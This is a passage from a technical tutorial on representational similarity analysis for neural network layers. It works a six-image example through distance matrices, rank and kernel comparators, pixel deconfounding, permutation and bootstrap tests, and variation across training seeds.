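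Standard PCA also subtracts the average pattern of all the images before rotating, which moves the origin and so changes the angles between patterns. Only the Euclidean distances are unchanged by both steps. Because 1,000 points span at most 999 dimensions around their average, PCA fitted to 1,000 images also preserves the Euclidean distances between them if it keeps 999 axes. Keeping only 50 would usually shrink the distances and might discard a direction in which the categories differ.

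Some researchers subtract the average pattern over all images from each image's pattern. Suppose the average is (10, 2), and two images have the patterns (10, 1) and (10, 3). Their cosine distance is only 0.02, because the large activation they share dominates the angle. After the subtraction, the patterns become (0, −1) and (0, 1), and their cosine distance is 2, the maximum. In the networks of Mehrer and colleagues, this subtraction made the copies' cosine and correlation matrices slightly more alike. Its disadvantage is that it makes the distance between two images depend on which other images are in the set.

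### Six images on two units

A small example shows the complete calculation. Three images belong to category *a* and three to category *b*, and the layer has two units. The activation patterns are a1 (1, 0), a2 (2, 0), a3 (1, 1), b1 (5, 4), b2 (6, 4) and b3 (2, 2). The squared Euclidean distance between a1 and b1 is (1 − 5)² + (0 − 4)² = 32. The same calculation for every pair gives this matrix:

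| | a1 | a2 | a3 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 41 | 5 |
| **a2** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25 | 32 | 4 |
| **a3** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 34 | 2 |
| **b1** | 32 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| **b2** | 41 | 32 | 34 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| **b3** | 5 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 0 |

Category *a* forms a clear block of small distances, and b1 and b2 are also close together. But b3 is at most 5 from every image in category *a* and at least 13 from b1 and b2. A linear classifier could still separate the categories perfectly, since the two activations add up to 2 or less for every image in *a* and 4 or more for every image in *b*.

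Under cosine distance, b3 is grouped with its own category, and a3 looks misplaced instead. The patterns a3 and b3 point in the same direction, so the distance between them is 0. Both are within 0.02 of b1 and b2 but 0.29 from a1 and a2. Correlation distance needs a layer with many units. It is useless here because with two units it can only be 0 or 2, and it is undefined for a3 and b3, whose two activations are equal.

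The six images give 15 distances, and doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the number of distances. The 1,000 images in the study by Mehrer and colleagues give 499,500 distances, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would give almost 50 million. At four bytes per number, the full square matrix for that set would take 400 megabytes. For large sets, a researcher can compute separate matrices for several batches of images, as *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models* does with five.

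Theiss speeds up the calculation by rewriting the squared distance as Σ*x*ₖ² + Σ*y*ₖ² − 2Σ*x*ₖ*y*ₖ. For a1 and b1, this is 1 + 41 − 10 = 32, as before. A single matrix multiplication gives the last term for all pairs.

### When noise matters

In evaluation mode, the same photograph gives the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. The 15 distances above therefore contain no measurement noise. Noise enters when the researcher averages the patterns in each category and treats the result as typical of that category, because photographs of three other dogs would have given a different average.

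This kind of noise makes squared distances too large on average. For example, a unit might have an activation of 0 for half of the images in each of two categories and 2 for the other half. If the researcher draws one image from each category, the squared distance is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, so it averages 2, although the true distance between the category averages is 0. *Representational models*, which deals with the same problem in brain recordings, says the bias arises because the noise terms are squared and summed, so an error in either direction adds a positive amount.

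For randomly drawn images, the expected squared distance between two category averages is

true squared distance + *V*ₐ/*n*ₐ + *V*ᵦ/*n*ᵦ,

where *V* is the variance among images within a category, summed over all units, and *n* is the number of images averaged. In the one-unit example, both variances are 1 and both *n* are 1, which gives the excess of 2. In the six-image example, the category averages are (1.33, 0.33) and (4.33, 3.33), and the squared distance between them is 18. The estimated variances are 0.67 and 5.67, so the expected excess is about 2.1. With 30 images per category it would be about 0.2.

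If every category has the same variance and the same number of images, all squared distances grow by the same amount and their order stays the same. Otherwise, as *Statistical inference on representational geometries* points out, the bias differs between distances and can introduce false structure. Suppose the true squared distances between three category averages are all 10, and the researcher averages ten images of each category. If two categories have a variance of 2 and the third has a variance of 20, the expected squared distances are 10.4 between the first two and 12.2 from each of them to the third, so the third category seems to stand apart only because its images are more varied.

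Cross-validation removes the bias. The researcher divides each category's images into separate groups and computes the difference between the two categories' averages within each group. They then multiply the difference from one group by the difference from another, unit by unit, and add up the products, instead of multiplying a difference by itself. Each difference is the true difference plus an error. Because the groups contain different images, their errors are independent, so the product of those errors is zero on average.

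In the one-unit example, the product of two independent differences is 4 one time in eight, −4 one time in eight, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0, the true distance. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* describes the same behaviour for brain data. When the true distance is 0, any noise makes the usual estimate positive, while the cross-validated estimates scatter evenly around 0, so some are negative. Replacing the negative estimates with 0 would bring the bias back.

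For the six images, the groups could be a1 with b1, a2 with b2, and a3 with b3. The differences are (4, 4), (4, 4) and (1, 1). The dot product of the first two is 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 32, and the dot product of either with the third is 8. The average of 32, 8 and 8 is 16, compared with 18 without cross-validation. Other pairings give slightly different results, and the average over all of them is 15.9, which equals 18 minus the estimated excess of 2.1.

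*Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* uses a version of this method to compare brain activity for different fingers across scanning sessions. Its measure is the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for noise that is correlated across locations in the brain. Without that correction, the formula is the same as the calculation above.

A brain study can get independent groups by showing the same images again. Showing a network the same images again would repeat exactly the same error, so the groups must contain different images, and near-duplicates should stay in the same group. Cross-validation also requires a distance that multiplies a difference by itself, such as squared Euclidean distance, so it does not apply directly to correlation distance.

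## Scoring a layer against the labels

Researchers use several formulas to score how well a layer matches the labels. For the six images in the previous section, these formulas give values from 0.39 to 0.81. Much of that spread arises because the formulas have different scales, so a score means little unless the reader knows what the best possible layer would get.

### From two matrices to two lists

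Each distance appears twice in an RDM, so the researcher reads off only the upper triangle (the cells above the diagonal), row by row. For the six images this gives two lists of 15 numbers:

| | Distances, from a1–a2 to b2–b3 |
|---|---|
| Layer | 1, 1, 32, 41, 5, 2, 25, 32, 4, 25, 34, 2, 1, 13, 20 |
| Labels | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The six same-category distances average 6.33 and the nine between-category distances average 22.22, so the layer groups the images by category overall, despite the misplaced b3.

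Leaving out the diagonal matters because its zeros agree in every pair of RDMs, whatever the layer does. Including all 36 cells of both matrices would raise the Pearson correlation for this example from 0.55 to 0.64.

### Five comparators

In the formulas below, *d*ₖ and *m*ₖ are the *k*th distances in the layer's list and the label list, d̄ and m̄ are the lists' averages, and *N* is the number of distances in each list. The ranks of *d*ₖ and *m*ₖ are *r*ₖ and *s*ₖ, and tied distances share their average rank. *C* is the number of pairs of distances that are in the same order in both lists, and *D* is the number that are in opposite orders.

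| Comparator | Formula | Six images |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Σ*d*ₖ*m*ₖ / (√Σ*d*ₖ² · √Σ*m*ₖ²) | 0.81 |
| Pearson correlation | Σ(*d*ₖ − d̄)(*m*ₖ − m̄) / (√Σ(*d*ₖ − d̄)² · √Σ(*m*ₖ − m̄)²) | 0.55 |
| Spearman's rho | Pearson correlation of *r*ₖ and *s*ₖ | 0.65 |
| Kendall's tau-a | (*C* − *D*) / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2) | 0.39 |
| Rho-a | 12Σ*r*ₖ*s*ₖ/(*N*³ − *N*) − 3(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1) | 0.55 |

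The label matrix's predictions depend on the comparator. For cosine similarity, a predicted 0 means a distance of 0, so the same/different matrix implies that all dogs have the same activation pattern, which few researchers want to claim. Cosine similarity also gives high values to layers with no category structure. If all 15 distances were equal, it would be 0.77, only slightly less than the 0.81 above.

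Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so adding a constant to every distance does not change the correlation. This is useful when noise has inflated all the distances equally, but it discards information. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, simulated data from two models that had the same categories but different ratios of within-category to between-category distance. Pearson correlation identified the right model only half the time, no better than chance, while cosine similarity could distinguish the two.

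The other three comparators use only the order of the distances. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) prefer rank correlations for brain data because they see no general reason to expect a linear relationship between predicted and measured distances. The same reasoning applies to labels, since "different categories lie further apart" is a claim about order. Using rank correlations may change the results only slightly. When *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) replaced Pearson with Spearman in comparing brains and models, the results across brain regions correlated at 0.99 with the originals.

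Tau-a is the easiest to work out by hand. The 15 distances form 105 pairs, of which 54 combine a same-category distance with a different-category one. The different-category distance is larger in 47 of these and smaller in 6, and one pair is tied at 2. The score is (47 − 6)/105 = 41/105 = 0.39. The remaining 51 pairs are tied in the label matrix, so they count only in the denominator.

### Why ties call for tau-a or rho-a

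A same/different matrix consists almost entirely of ties, and Spearman's rho favours predictions with ties. Suppose a layer's four distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A category model predicts 0, 0, 1, 1, and a more detailed model predicts 1, 2, 4, 3. Both models correctly put the first two distances below the last two. The detailed model also orders the distances within each pair, getting the first pair right and the second wrong, as random guessing would on average. Spearman's rho nevertheless gives the category model 0.89 and the detailed model 0.80. Tau-a gives both 0.67, and rho-a gives both 0.80.

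Rho-a is the average Spearman correlation over all ways of breaking the ties. In this example, there are four ways to break the ties in the category model, and they give correlations of 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The formula in the table gives the average directly, without random sampling.

Nili and colleagues recommended tau-a whenever a model that predicts ties is compared with a more detailed one, and Spearman's rho when no model predicts ties. They also warned that the Kendall function in Matlab, which their toolbox runs on, calculates tau-b, a variant that handles ties differently. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* uses tau-a for its category matrices, as Nili and colleagues recommended. Tau-a is slow to compute for large matrices, however, and *Statistical inference on representational geometries* later proposed replacing it with rho-a,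 which treats ties as fairly as tau-a and takes no longer to compute than Spearman's rho.

The choice among the three rank comparators matters most when a researcher tests whether a label RDM fits a layer better than a control RDM with few ties, such as one based on pixel distance. If the researcher only scores layers against a single same/different matrix, and the layers' own distances have few ties, all three comparators put the layers in the same order.

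### The highest attainable score

A layer separates the categories as well as possible by rank when every same-category distance is smaller than every different-category distance. If no two of its distances are equal, such a layer still scores only 0.85 on Spearman's rho, 0.72 on rho-a and 54/105 = 0.51 on tau-a for six images in two categories, because the label matrix has ties where the layer's distances differ.

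If *w* pairs of images share a category and *b* pairs do not, the maximum is *wb*/(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) for tau-a, 3*wb*/(*N*² − 1) for rho-a, and the square root of the rho-a value for Spearman's rho. The maximum falls quickly as the number of categories grows:

| Images | Equal categories | Spearman's rho | Rho-a | Tau-a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 96 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
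| 16 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

A tau-a of 0.15 is about nine-tenths of the maximum possible score for 100 images in ten categories, but less than a third of the maximum for 96 images in two. For a hierarchical or graded label matrix, scoring the matrix against itself with tau-a or rho-a gives the maximum. Spearman's rho doesn't work for this because it gives 1, a score that no layer without tied distances can reach.

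Dividing by the maximum makes the scores easier to interpret. In the six-image example, all three rank comparators come to 0.76 of their maximum. For a same/different matrix, the rescaled tau-a and rho-a are always identical and depend only on how often a different-category pair has a larger distance than a same-category pair. In the example, this is true of 88% of comparisons between the two kinds of pair, counting a tie as half. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.76. Ecologists use the same quantity, under the name ANOSIM, to compare the species found at different sites.

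Brain researchers often report another upper limit, the noise ceiling, which estimates how well the true model would score given measurement noise and differences between people. The maximum in the table applies even to a single network without noise, because it comes from the ties alone.

Pearson correlation can reach 1 only if all same-category distances are equal to each other and all different-category distances are equal to each other. A layer can separate every category cleanly and still score far below 1.

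### Ratios, silhouettes and clusters

Some researchers skip the label matrix and measure how compact and separate the categories are. The simplest score divides the average within-category distance by the average between-category distance. For the six images it is 6.33/22.22 = 0.29, where 1 would mean no grouping. Using Euclidean distances instead of squared ones would raise the score to 0.48 but leave the result of every rank comparator unchanged.

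*Contextual associations represented both in neural networks and human behavior* (Aminoff, Baror and colleagues, 2022) uses a ratio of similarities, which rises above 1 when a layer groups the images. Aminoff and colleagues showed VGG-16, an object-recognition network, five photographs each of 146 kinds of object on white backgrounds. In the last hidden layer, photographs of the same kind of object were 3.05 times as similar as photographs of different kinds. Photographs of the same kind were also more alike in their raw pixels, so the ratio alone does not show how much of the grouping goes beyond appearance. Objects from the same setting, such as a hairdryer and a barber chair, had a ratio of 2.01, although they were not significantly more alike in pixels or edge directions than unrelated objects. The researchers excluded two such pairs because their ratios were so extreme. The denominators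 of those ratios may have been close to zero, which can make a ratio arbitrarily large.

Unlike a correlation, the silhouette score shows which images are out of place, because it gives each image its own value. That value is (*v* − *u*)/max(*u*, *v*), where *u* is the image's average distance to the rest of its own category and *v* is its average distance to the nearest other category. A value near 1 means the image is much closer to its own category than to any other, and a negative value means it is closer to another one. For b3, *u* is 16.5 and *v* is 3.67, so its silhouette is −0.78. The other five images score between 0.71 and 0.96, and the average over all six is 0.58.

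A third approach uses an algorithm to cluster the images by distance alone, then measures how much information the clusters provide about the labels, known as their mutual information. With two clusters, a standard algorithm would put b3 with the three images of category *a*. Knowing an image's cluster would then provide 0.46 bits of information about its label, out of the 1 bit needed to determine which of two equally common labels it has. De Paolis and colleagues used this kind of approach to compare texture groupings with human labels. The result depends on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters requested.

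These scores can disagree sharply with a correlation. If every within-category distance is 101 and every between-category distance is 102, the Pearson correlation with the same/different matrix is 1, but the distance ratio is 0.99 and the silhouette is 0.01 because the categories are barely separated. Even a tiny difference can produce a high correlation if it is consistent, so a researcher interested in the size of the separation should also report a ratio or silhouette.

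A layer can also separate the categories well and still have a low correlation with the labels. Suppose that, for the 16 photographs of dogs, cats, cars and trucks, the distance is 1 within each category, 2 between dogs and cats or between cars and trucks, and 20 between any animal and any vehicle. A clustering algorithm set to find four groups would recover the labels exactly, but the Pearson correlation with the same/different matrix is only 0.57, because that matrix places dogs as far from cats as from trucks. The correlation with the hierarchical matrix is 0.92. A low correlation may therefore mean that the researcher has described the relations between categories badly, not that the layer mixes the categories up.

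### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular score for comparing two networks, and it also works with labels. It uses similarities where RSA uses distances. The researcher first subtracts each unit's average activation over all the images. Then, for every two images *i* and *j*, the researcher multiplies the two activation patterns unit by unit and adds up the products. The results form a similarity matrix called a kernel, *K*. The labels get a kernel *L* in the same way, from patterns that have a 1 for the image's own category and a 0 for every other. The score is

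CKA = Σ*K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / (√Σ*K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ*L*ᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all cells, including the diagonal. For the six images, *L* is 0.5 wherever two images share a category and −0.5 elsewhere. The top of the fraction is 81, the two roots are 37.96 and 3, and CKA is 0.71.

Subtracting the averages is essential because the score otherwise depends on the proportion of points with each label. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) gives an example in which all points with one label sit at (−1, 0) and all points with the other sit at (1, 0). The labels are perfectly separated, and the centred score is 1 whatever the proportions. The older uncentred score is only 0.71 when the labels are equally common.

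CKA and RSA start from the same information. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* converts squared Euclidean distances to the centred kernel by subtracting from each distance the averages of its row and column, adding the average of the whole matrix, and multiplying by −½. The two methods differ in the weight they give to parts of the matrix. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that adding a centring step to RSA makes the two largely equivalent. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states the result for linear and nonlinear versions.

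Diedrichsen and colleagues had reached a closely related result from the statistics of noisy distances. An error in the pattern for a1 affects its distances to both a2 and a3. If the noise is equal and independent across images and the true distances are all zero, two distances that share an image correlate at 0.25. Ordinary cosine similarity treats each distance as separate evidence. A whitened comparison corrects for this correlation by giving less weight to changes that noise tends to produce in many distances at once. The strongest of these is a shift in the average distance.

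For squared Euclidean distances without cross-validation, and with equal and independent noise, whitened cosine similarity is exactly the CKA formula above. For the six images it is therefore 0.71, compared with 0.81 for ordinary cosine similarity. In earlier simulations of brain experiments, Diedrichsen and colleagues chose the correct model 3 to 12% less often when they ignored the dependence between distances. Whitening helps there by accounting for measurement noise, so for single images in evaluation mode it mainly weights the distances differently.

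The weights can change the results. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, the brain study that swapped Pearson for Spearman, also tried CKA. The CKA results correlated with the originals at 0.91, compared with 0.99 for Spearman. CKA raised the scores of one high-level visual region and lowered those of early visual cortex. The study attributes both changes to CKA giving more influence to the few directions in which responses vary most. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) compares network kernels with labels on held-out data and finds that the formula can affect the direction of a trend. Early in training, before the error dropped, the match rose with one measure of the kernel's overall size but sometimes fell with the measure CKA uses.

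Zero is also the wrong baseline for CKA, because a layer with no category structure can score above it. If *n* images in *c* equal categories all lie equally far apart, the layer's CKA with the labels is √((*c* − 1)/(*n* − 1)). This is 0.45 for the six images and 0.30 for 100 images in ten categories. Random patterns over very many units are almost equally far apart, so a wide layer can score higher than a narrow one without grouping the images. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that raw CKA between pairs of unrelated random patterns also rose with the number of units per image. They correct for this with a baseline from shuffled images, which the next section discusses. Diedrichsen and colleagues suggest comparing every whitened score with that of a model in which all distances are equal.

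Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that measuring only some of the units creates another bias. Neuroscientists can rarely measure every neuron, but anyone studying a network can avoid this bias by recording the whole layer.

### Taking out pixel similarity

None of these scores shows whether the layer's distances follow category or something that varies with it, such as brightness. To discount what a control RDM explains, the researcher can calculate the partial correlation

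(*p* − *qt*) / √((1 − *q*²)(1 − *t*²)),

where *p* is the correlation between layer and labels, *q* between layer and control, and *t* between labels and control.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each of the six images is a single pixel. The values are 1, 2 and 2 for category *a* and 6, 7 and 3 for category *b*, and the control distance between two images is the difference between their values. Image b3 is darker than the other images in its category, as its position in the layer would suggest. The three correlations are *p* = 0.552, *q* = 0.979 and *t* = 0.518, and the partial correlation is 0.26, less than half the original label match *p*.

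The partial correlation of 0.26 may make the labels' contribution seem larger than it is. Pixel distance alone explains 95.8% of the variance in the layer's distances, and the labels explain about 7% of the remaining 4.2%. Multiple regression shows this more directly, by predicting the layer's distances from a weighted sum of the label and pixel matrices. With all three matrices scaled to the same spread, the weights are 0.95 for pixels and 0.06 for labels, and adding the labels raises the explained variance from 95.8% to only 96.1%.

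Regression can include several rival matrices at once, whereas the formula above controls for only one. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* fits seven candidate matrices to activity in four human brain regions. Participants judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one task and by their branches in another. Early visual cortex responded to both features in both tasks, while frontal and parietal regions mainly separated the trees by the feature relevant to the current task.

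The same problem affects comparisons between two networks, because both receive the same images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using the first layer of ResNet-18 and 20 CIFAR-10 images. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to all the weights of a pretrained one. CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks, but only 0.95 between the intact pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Images with similar pixels stayed similar even in the random networks, which was enough to make the two networks score as similar.

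Cui and colleagues calculate a similarity or distance matrix from the pixels, scale it to fit the layer's matrix as closely as possible, and subtract it from the layer's matrix. They do this for both networks and compare what is left. After the correction, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72. A researcher scoring a layer against labels can make the same subtraction first. The result may differ from a partial correlation because Cui and colleagues fit no constant term.

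In a larger test, they compared an ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of these pairs were more similar than nearly all pairs of noise-filled random networks. The table gives the share of trained pairs that passed, for the first five of the network's eight blocks of layers:

| Block | RSA | RSA, corrected | CKA | CKA, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
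| 2 | 0% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No score detected the trained pairs in the last three blocks either. Cui and colleagues suggest that networks trained on different classes may really differ there, which would leave little similarity to detect. They also acknowledge that their subtraction assumes pixel similarity simply adds to the rest of a deep layer's structure, which may not be true. Using the preceding layer's matrix in place of the pixel matrix improved detection in deep blocks, but it also removes all the structure that earlier layers have already produced. A label score computed this way would measure how much category structure a layer adds to the one before it, which can be close to zero even where the categories are well separated.

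## Testing whether a label match exceeds chance

The six images in the running example have a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with their labels. To judge that score, the researcher needs to know how often unrelated labels would do as well. Statistics software usually reports a p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this high if the two lists were unrelated. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The standard formula gives about 0.016 for this correlation over 15 distances. That is too low, because the formula assumes 15 independent observations, but the distances all come from the same six images.

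### Why the distances are not independent

In a set of 100 images, each image contributes to 99 of the 4,950 distances. The distances also constrain one another. If image 1 is close to image 2 and image 2 is close to image 3, then images 1 and 3 cannot be far apart. A small coincidence among the images can therefore produce hundreds of distances that seem to support the labels.

Suppose a layer responds only to brightness, so that 50 bright images share one activation pattern and 50 dark images share another. Someone then labels 50 of the images "dog" and 50 "truck" at random. On average 25 of the dogs are bright, but in 2.7% of labellings the dogs split 31 to 19 or more unevenly between bright and dark. For a 31 to 19 split, the ordinary test gives a p-value below 0.0004 when the correct value is 0.027.

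### Shuffling the labels

The label permutation test, also known as the Mantel test, avoids this error by leaving the layer's RDM untouched. The researcher first calculates the true label match, then shuffles the labels among the images, builds a new label RDM from the shuffled labels and scores the layer against it. After *K* shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true one) / (*K* + 1).

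The 1 counts the true labelling as one of the possible orders, so the p-value can never be zero. The test should shuffle the labels of whole images rather than individual cells of the matrix, because shuffling cells would break the links between distances that share an image and bring back the original error.

Six images can form two groups of three in only 10 different ways, so the example needs no random sampling:

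| Split | Average distance within groups | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| a1 a2 a3 / b1 b2 b3 (true labels) | 6.33 | 0.55 |
| a1 a3 b3 / a2 b1 b2 | 11.00 | 0.28 |
| a1 a2 b3 / a3 b1 b2 | 11.67 | 0.24 |
| a1 b1 b2 / a2 a3 b3 | 13.67 | 0.13 |
| Three other splits | 19.00 | −0.18 |
| The last three splits | 19.67 | −0.22 |

The true split fits best, so the p-value is 1/10 = 0.1. This is the smallest p-value the design allows, however well a layer separates the categories, so the experiment cannot reach significance at 0.05. More shuffles would not help, because about a tenth of them would reproduce the true split. With four images in each of two categories, there are 35 splits and the smallest possible p-value is 0.029. The 16 photographs of dogs, cats, cars and trucks allow more than 2.6 million splits.

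For larger sets, a random sample of shuffles is enough. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200. The test is fast because it shuffles only the labels, so the distances don't need to be recomputed.

The test assumes that any image could just as well have had any other image's label. This assumption fails if the 50 dog photographs show only five dogs, since photographs of one animal tend to be close together whether or not the layer groups dogs in general. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases, such as moving all the photographs of one animal together. The test then has one independent unit per animal.

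A significant result is weak evidence for the explanation being tested. Schütt and colleagues point out in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that physically similar images tend to be similar in every representation, so even very different systems usually have positively correlated RDMs. In the example of animals on grass and vehicles on roads, a layer that responds only to the background would easily produce a significant result in the permutation test. Testing whether the label RDM fits better than the control RDMs is more informative.

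### Resampling images and categories

The permutation test shows whether unrelated labels could explain the score, but not how much the score would change with different images. Bootstrapping estimates this by treating the sample as a stand-in for all the images the researcher might have used. If there are 100 images, the researcher draws 100 from them at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the label match. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores give an approximate confidence interval.

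Because some images are repeated, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs in a typical draw consist of an image and its own copy. Like the zeros on the diagonal, these pairs would agree with the labels whatever the layer does. With ten equal categories, they would make up about a tenth of all same-category pairs, so Schütt and colleagues leave them out.

To compare two layers or two networks, the researcher should use the same bootstrap draws for both and calculate the difference in each draw. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, did this with 720 images to compare trained and untrained networks with human brain scans. An untrained network matched early visual cortex better than a trained one by 0.030, with an interval from 0.018 to 0.042. In a later reanalysis that put all units on the same scale, the difference reversed to −0.011,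 with an interval from −0.017 to −0.005. Both intervals exclude zero, but neither includes the uncertainty from the choice of analysis, since the bootstrap only resamples images.

Resampling images supports conclusions about new photographs from the same categories. A claim that a layer groups objects by kind in general also requires resampling the categories. The researcher draws ten categories with replacement from the original ten and takes all the images in each. If "dog" comes up twice, both copies must keep the same label, because treating them as different categories would penalise the layer for placing dogs near dogs. The researcher must again exclude pairs made up of an image and its own copy.

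Resampling categories with replacement works poorly when there are few of them. Ten draws from ten categories usually include only six or seven different ones. With two categories, half of the resamples contain only one of them, so there are no between-category distances to score. Sometimes, however, a study already includes every category, so there are no others to generalise to. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that covered all five fingers. A network trained on CIFAR-10 distinguishes ten categories, and the image set can include them all.

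### How often these procedures go wrong

Schütt and colleagues checked their procedures on data for which they knew the right answer. In one simulation, two models predicted brain responses equally well over a pool of 1,000 images, and each simulated experiment used a sample of those images. Any significant difference between the models was therefore a false positive, and a valid test at the 0.05 level should produce one in at most 5% of experiments.

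Tests that allowed only for differences between people had a false-positive rate that grew with the number of people, reaching 60% with 40 people. One of the models always fits a particular sample of images slightly better by luck, and measuring more people makes that advantage look more certain. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% in tests that also resampled the images.

In a second simulation, they generated artificial brain scans from one layer of AlexNet and tested whether the analysis could identify the layer. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the right one in only 1.5% of cases. The bootstrap estimated the uncertainty accurately with 40 or more images. With fewer, it overestimated the uncertainty, which makes the test cautious. Results from resampled human brain scans and mouse recordings were similar.

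These simulations compared models with brain data, whereas a study of label matches in networks usually has no human participants. It still has a second source of variation, because training the same network again can give a different matrix.

### Differences between training runs

A network's starting weights are generated randomly from a number called the seed. Mehrer and colleagues compared ten copies of a nine-layer network that differed only in this seed. All ten were trained on the same images in the same order, and their accuracies were between 84.4% and 85.9%. Their distance matrices were very similar in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44% in the last, a correlation of about 0.66.

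The size of the effect depends on the architecture. In a seven-layer network, the shared variance fell to 71%. Across ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and 84% in the layer just before the output. In the nine-layer network, changing the seed made about as much difference as training on different images of the same categories.

Most of this variation was within categories. When Mehrer and colleagues first averaged the activation patterns in each category, the copies' last-layer matrices shared 88% of their variance. Averaging alone does not explain the increase, because matrices built from averages of randomly chosen images were significantly less consistent across copies. The copies therefore arranged the categories similarly, but differed in details such as which dogs resembled which other dogs. A same/different matrix ignores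 differences within categories, so the label match may vary less between runs than the full matrix does, but the researcher has to measure this.

Later studies vary in how much difference they find. *Visual perception of liquids* used CKA to compare 100 networks with different starting weights and training orders, and found very similar activations, with scores just below 1 in the first layer. When Cui and colleagues compared ResNet-18 networks with different starting weights, each layer best matched the corresponding layer of the other network. This is compatible with Mehrer and colleagues' results, since a layer's best match can still differ from it considerably. In models of neural recordings, *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) attributes 57–69% of the variance in its representational measures to the seed.

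A single trained network is therefore not enough to show that the training task caused a high label match. Even if the task made no difference, a network trained to recognise dogs and trucks would score higher than one trained on other categories half the time. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to divide the six networks into two equal groups, so the p-value is 0.05 if all three dog-and-truck networks score higher than the other three. With five runs of each, it could be as low as 1/252, or 0.004. Bootstrapping over images cannot replace these extra runs, because it only shows how one network would respond to other images.

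Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment. When there are only a few runs, a t-test across them is safer than a bootstrap. Schütt and colleagues note that if five matrices all correlate positively with a model, every bootstrap average is also positive, so the result counts as significant at any level.

Comparisons between runs, like distances between images, are not independent. Ten runs give 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which trained ten copies of each of its language models, calculates confidence intervals by leaving out one whole model at a time. Untrained networks also need several seeds. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), the differences between untrained copies were smaller overall than the gap between untrained and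 pretrained networks, but they were larger for the convolutional networks than for a vision transformer.

To generalise to new images and new runs at once, the researcher can resample both, but this overestimates the uncertainty. Let *I* be the variance due to images, *R* the variance due to runs and *X* the variance due to runs responding differently to particular images. The true variance is *I* + *R* + *X*, but Schütt and colleagues show that the combined bootstrap gives approximately *I* + *R* + 3*X*. Resampling only images gives *I* + *X*, and resampling only runs gives *R* + *X*. They correct the overestimate by adding these last two, doubling the sum and subtracting the combined estimate. If *I* is 4, *R* is 1 and *X* is 2, the combined bootstrap gives 11, and the correction gives 2 × (6 + 3) − 11 = 7, the true value.

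### What a noise ceiling means for a network

Brain researchers usually give a lower and an upper estimate of the noise ceiling. The lower estimate compares each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's, while the upper estimate includes the person's own RDM in the average. Neither applies to a single network in evaluation mode, because its matrix is identical on every run.

A ceiling makes sense for a group of training runs. The researcher compares each run's RDM with the average of the others to measure how much structure the runs share. If the label RDM matches each run as closely as that average does, the labels predict a new run as well as the other runs do. If the match is weaker, the runs share structure that the labels don't capture, which could be visual similarity or a relation between categories that a same/different matrix doesn't encode.

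The upper estimate is nearly useless with few runs because each matrix makes up a large part of the average it is compared with. Leutenegger found an upper estimate of 0.572 for three people's brain scans in early visual cortex. Shuffling the image labels separately for each person, so that the matrices had nothing in common, only lowered it to 0.548. In theory, the Pearson correlation between one of *n* unrelated, equally variable matrices and their average is 1/√*n*, which is 0.58 for three runs and 0.32 for ten.

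Some researchers divide a score by the ceiling to show how much of the possible match a model achieves, but this ratio can rise even when the score falls. *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* describes models trained to be more similar across the individuals whose neural recordings they used. As the weight on that goal increased, their average agreement fell from 0.153 to 0.135, but the lower ceiling fell by 0.074, so the models appeared to be getting closer to the ceiling. Researchers who report the ratio should also report the score and the ceiling.

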